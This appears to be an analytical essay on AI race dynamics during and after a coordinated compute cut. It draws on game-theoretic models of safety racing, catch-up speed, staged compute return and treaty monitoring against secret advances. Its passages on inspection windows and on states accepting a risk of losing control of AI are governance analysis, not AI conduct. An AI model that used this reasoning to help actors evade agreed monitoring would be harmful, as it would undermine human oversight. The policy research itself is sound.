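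Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.6 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the second team could win by dropping to just under 0.3, and it would, because a 30 percent chance of success is better than a defeat worth nothing. The leader therefore has to reduce its safety level to 0.6, where the second team could at best draw level by taking no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 40 percent. If the lead were 0.3, the leader could keep a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70 percent.

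In the model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, halving the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 would lower the leader's safety from 1 to 0.6. More competitors also make the race more dangerous, because the top two teams tend to be closer in capability. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the model gives an average chance of disaster of 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

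These leads are measured in units of safety, and nobody knows how many months a lead of 0.3 would be. The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption. In its model of a race between two states, a higher score only raises the chance of winning, and the size of the increase depends on the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1 and a 98 percent chance at 20.

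Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. How decisive an AI race would be depends largely on how quickly advances spread. A small lead would matter little if followers could still copy each advance within months. But if the first developer to automate AI research gained a permanent lead, being a few weeks ahead could be worth a great deal of risk.

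### When followers give up

Economists have studied a similar question in patent races, where the first firm to make a discovery takes most of the reward. In the simplest example in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983), research is profitable for one firm but not for two. If the firm behind can never overtake, it drops out immediately, even if its rival's head start is tiny, because it can foresee that it will have to quit later anyway.

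The result changes if the follower can jump ahead, either by finishing an early stage of the research first or by making progress before the leader notices. In that case, firms that are nearly even compete hard, and a follower drops out only once the leader is far enough ahead. This version fits AI better because the lead has changed repeatedly.

In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that both sides try harder as the gap shrinks and that the leader tries harder than the follower. In *Dynamic R&D Competition*, Grossman and Shapiro (1987) found that both firms step up their research if the follower catches up.

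Laboratory experiments support this only in part. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players invested most when tied and least when behind. But Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty*, a test of the Harris and Vickers model, found that leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. In his experiment, investment mostly did not respond to the gap as the theory predicts.

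Followers in AI also show little sign of giving up. Chinese developers have been behind since 2023 and have kept investing. A patent race usually has one prize, whereas the second-best language model still earns money, and a government may want its own models whether or not they are profitable. A cut that preserved the American lead would therefore probably not end the race, though it might keep the race from intensifying.

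### When followers gamble

Patent-race models measure effort, but a follower can also respond to being behind by taking more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, is a 2022 model of when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, the follower is willing to cut corners on safety for a chance to win. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up.

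China's best developers are a few months behind, so they count as a capable follower, and relations between the two governments are hostile enough to make the second case plausible. Narrowing the gap through a cut would not necessarily reduce the danger, because the benefit in the model comes when the follower catches up, and an equal cut would probably leave it behind. A follower that had halved the gap might be close enough to win by cutting corners but too far behind to win otherwise.

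An experiment offers weak support for the idea that being behind encourages risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race in pairs. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised a player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a one in five chance of being the last.

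Players tended to choose unsafe development more often when behind and less often when ahead. When both players had just chosen safe development, each additional step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. But this effect was significant only when the analysis included the players' first choices, and it disappeared among players who had just chosen unsafe development. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one.

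These findings were exploratory. The experiment did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance about the level of risk and people's attitudes to it. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The opponent effect may matter most at a restart, because the first developer to announce a rushed training run could prompt others to rush theirs.

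Racing pressure might also depend on whether rivals know how close they are. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows anyone's capabilities, including their own. A cut is unlikely to create that much ignorance, but developers could know their own progress while hiding it from others. Emery-Xu and colleagues found such secrecy more dangerous than public knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh also found, using a model, that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Leaders that withheld their best models during the cut might therefore protect their lead but make a restart harder to coordinate.

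### The first year after the cut

If we extend Gan's model of catch-up to the restart, a 90 percent cut that lasts a year and doesn't slow diffusion reduces the gap to about half its old size. On the last day of the cut, the follower would be nearly ten calendar months behind. Once both developers returned to their old pace, the same gap would equal about three months of progress, compared with six before the cut.

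The gap would then start to widen again. The leader would return to full speed at once, but the follower would have only half as much left to copy. Suppose the gap had shrunk from 100 units to 50 and the leader advances 13 units a month. The follower would start at about 7.7 units a month, 2.4 from its own research and 5.3 from diffusion. The gap would grow to 55 units in the first month, then more slowly as the follower had more to copy.

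With diffusion at 10.6 percent of the gap a month, the gap after *t* months is

gap / old gap = 1 − 0.5 × e<sup>−0.106*t*</sup>

A year after the compute returns, the lead is 86 percent of its old size. The model gives about 96 percent for a starting lag of four months and about 83 percent for a lag of eight months. Racing pressure from a narrow gap would therefore be greatest on the day the compute returned and ease over the following year or two.

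When the compute returned, the follower would need about 11 months to catch up with a leader that halted, compared with 16 months before the cut. As the gap between them recovered, so would the leader's ability to stop safely.

These figures assume that diffusion continues unhindered during the cut. If it ran at half its old rate, the gap after a year would still be 83 percent of its old size, or about five months. If leaders held back their models enough that diffusion slowed more than research, the gap would be wider at the restart than before the cut. There might still be a rush, but it would have some cause other than a narrower gap.

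Officials might react less calmly to these differences than they do in a model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. A government that had counted on a six-month lead and found it was worth only three could be especially tempted to take that risk.

### Chips that accumulate during the cut

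Developers might get back more compute than they lost. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. If factories kept that pace during a one-year cut and every developer's share stayed the same, each would restart with 2.6 times the compute it had before the cut. If the cut were 90 percent, that would be 26 times what it had on the last day of the cut.

If research speed rises with the square root of compute, research would then go 1.6 times as fast as before the cut. At that speed, the lagging developer would cover a halved gap in less than two months. With the new chips, the gap would return to its old size in about six months instead of approaching it over several years, but even then the lagging developer would cover it in less than four months. Everyone would therefore have less time to react.

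It is uncertain how many chips people would buy if they couldn't switch them on. A fixed end date would encourage buying, since a developer without new chips on that date would fall behind those that had them. Leaders have more money to spend on idle chips, so the compute ratio could rise in their favour. Followers might gain instead if more of their chips had been outside the cut.

### A sudden or a staged return

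Authorities could return the compute in steps. The table compares a sudden return to the old level with a staged one, in which developers get 25 percent of their old compute at first, 50 percent after four months and all of it after eight. Both cases start from a halved gap, follow the square-root rule and add no new chips. The lead in months is the gap divided by the leader's speed at that time.

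| Months after the return begins | Sudden return: gap | Sudden return: lead | Staged return: gap | Staged return: lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% of old gap | 3.0 months | 50% | 6.0 months |
| 4 | 67% | 4.0 months | 50% | 4.2 months |
| 8 | 79% | 4.7 months | 57% | 3.4 months |
| 12 | 86% | 5.2 months | 72% | 4.3 months |
| 24 | 96% | 5.8 months | 92% | 5.5 months |

Returning the compute in stages preserves only slightly more of the lead than returning it all at once. The lead still falls to 3.4 months when the last chips come back, compared with 3.0 months after a sudden return. It also takes longer to recover, because the leader needs compute to extend its lead.

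The main benefit of returning the compute in stages is that the most dangerous point comes eight months later, after developers have run larger models at two intermediate levels. Authorities could use those months to test the models and delay the next step if they found a problem. A sudden return would not give them that chance. All the developers could begin their largest runs on the same day, and none would know for months whose run had gone best.

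A switch like Buterin's, whose weekly signatures authorise either all the chips or none, could still return computing power in stages. The signatories could approve one week in four at first, then two, and then every week. Every developer would regain the same share of its computing time, and nobody would have to inspect how developers divided it. Developers would have to pause their training runs during the unapproved weeks and resume them from saved copies.

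Returning compute in stages would work only if developers expected the authorities to enforce the stages. A developer that suspected a rival of running more chips than allowed would have a reason to start its own large training run early. If the authorities delayed a stage, the side that thought it was losing would press them to go ahead.

### The time to answer a secret advance

Rival governments might extend the cut into an agreement not to build more capable systems. Gan studies how long such an agreement could last if two countries stopped capability research but their stocks of chips kept growing. Each country would need enough time to notice and respond to a secret advance by the other before losing its position. Gan calls this time the response window.

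The time a follower would need to catch up by cheating shrinks as the agreement goes on, even though neither country's visible capabilities change. If compute doubles every six months, a follower that broke the agreement on its first day would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen capability level. If it waited a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years it would need 5.7. A rule requiring inspectors to detect cheating within ten months would therefore be adequate at the start but too slow a year later.

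Gan then calculates when monitoring could still deter cheating. In his example, each country values a mutual pause at 2.5 and an open race at 1.0. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond, but only the 1.0 of an open race if it is caught in time. Keeping the agreement is therefore worth 1.5 more than racing, while successful cheating is worth 2.2 more than racing. A country does better by keeping the agreement if the chance that cheating escapes detection is below 1.5 / 2.2, or about 68 percent.

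A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to reach the same chance of detection, but neither country will accept monitoring that costs more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. At Gan's assumed cost, monitoring exceeds that limit after 18.9 months of the pause, when the window falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

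The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, and he says they are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Preventing cheating would also take more monitoring than making it not worth the risk. At the level of monitoring where cheating stops being worth the risk, a cheater would still avoid being caught in time about two times out of three.

A leader has less time to respond to a rival with similar compute. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so at Gan's baseline cost the agreement could never start. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the follower with equal compute also learns nothing from the leader. It still shows a disadvantage of a compute cap, which would make the two countries' compute equal. A percentage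 cut would leave the follower with its smaller share of compute, giving the leader more time to respond.

A cut could also stop the window from shrinking, as long as the idle chips stayed off. At constant speeds, a follower limited to a tenth of its chips would need about 25 months to reach a leader that had stopped when the cut began. If the follower found a way to switch its old chips back on after a year, when the gap had halved, it would need about 11 more months to reach a leader that stood still, or seven if it had quadrupled its stock of chips during that year. Inspectors would therefore have to count the chips in warehouses as well as those in use.

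### Whether rivals should be close

People who support a slowdown disagree about whether the gap between leading developers and their followers should be allowed to narrow. Critics of *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of an American and Chinese slowdown, worry that followers could catch up with the frozen frontier during the deal and read everyone's published methods. If the deal then collapsed, they fear, dozens of developers around the world could try to build superintelligence, instead of the one leading company that might have built it before the deal.

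Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement raise doubts about whether any deal would last. One reads the plan as expecting its treaty to collapse eventually. The commenter who would rather restrict publication also wants Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replies by asking how that alternative could remain stable once both governments knew an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, since each could use it in secret. That method would need so little compute that a cut might no longer constrain either side.

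A goal of the scenario is for several companies and countries to have comparable capability, so that no single project can dominate the rest. A large lead may give a project time for safety work, but it also gives that project power over everyone else, and nobody can be sure it would use the time well.

Gan's agreement model partly supports both sides. Closer compute and capability shorten the time to respond, but a more equal split of control makes an agreement last longer. The agreement is viable for 18.9 months if the leader would get half of the control in an open race, 25.7 months if it would get 45 percent, and only 2.9 months if it would get 60 percent, because the follower then has less to gain from cooperating. Followers may therefore need some assurance that they won't lose everything, even if they remain behind technically.

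Near-equality between two governments also differs from near-equality among dozens of developers, because two governments can at least negotiate and inspect each other. The model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts less safety as the number of teams grows, and they suggest encouraging teams to merge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts those firms towards speed. A few well-monitored projects of similar strength would address much of the authors' concern about domination without creating the large number of competitors that their critics fear.

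An equal percentage cut alone is unlikely to produce that crowd. Small developers would still have few chips when the compute returned, and many could not afford to train a frontier model. The danger would be greater if governments combined the cut with full publication of methods, or instead set a cap that gave small developers as much compute as the leaders. The closest race would still be among the top American companies, which were only months apart before any cut. An agreement that reassured the US government about China would not remove the pressure those companies put on one another.

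### Safety work during the cut

Whether a narrower gap would be dangerous also depends on what researchers learned while the compute was off. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model by Joe Carlsmith in which an AI system is safe if its developer knows how to handle its level of capability. Racing increases capability faster, which leaves less time for safety research at each level. A compute cut would leave more time for that research if it slowed capability research more than safety research.

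That is plausible, because researchers can study existing models with a small number of chips. In Gan's illustrative calibration, half of safety research needs no compute, and a year of research at normal compute reduces the danger at every later capability level to 36 percent of what it would have been. If the other half slowed with the square root of compute, a year under a 90 percent cut would still reduce the danger to about 51 percent. Giving safety research five times its usual share of compute would lower that to about 41 percent. These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk, and lessons from old models might not apply to those trained after the restart.

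If the leader kept a wide lead, its own safety work would matter most, and it could use part of that lead to apply what it had learned. If the gap had narrowed, each extra month of testing would put more of the lead at risk, so methods that made precautions quicker would be especially valuable. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader 0.6 ahead can keep a safety level of 0.6. If its lead halved to 0.3 during the cut, it could still keep that level, provided safety research had also halved the speed lost to each precaution.

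Progress on safety may also encourage developers to take more risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that making the riskiest technologies safer can lead competitors that were not yet deploying them to start, which offsets some or all of the benefit. A developer that had used the period of reduced compute to improve its tests might treat a good result as a reason to return to full speed. Governments could limit this by agreeing in advance which results would justify each stage of restoring compute.

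With several developers near the frontier, the followers would need the safety methods too. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader alone pauses for as long as it can without being overtaken, and both countries eventually finish developing their most advanced systems. The chance of catastrophe is 94 percent if the follower does half as much safety research as the leader normally would, but 47 percent if it also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research would also help preserve an agreement, which in Gan's example would last 25.5 months instead of 18.9. The leader would therefore have good reason to share its safety methods while keeping its capability research secret, if it could separate the two.
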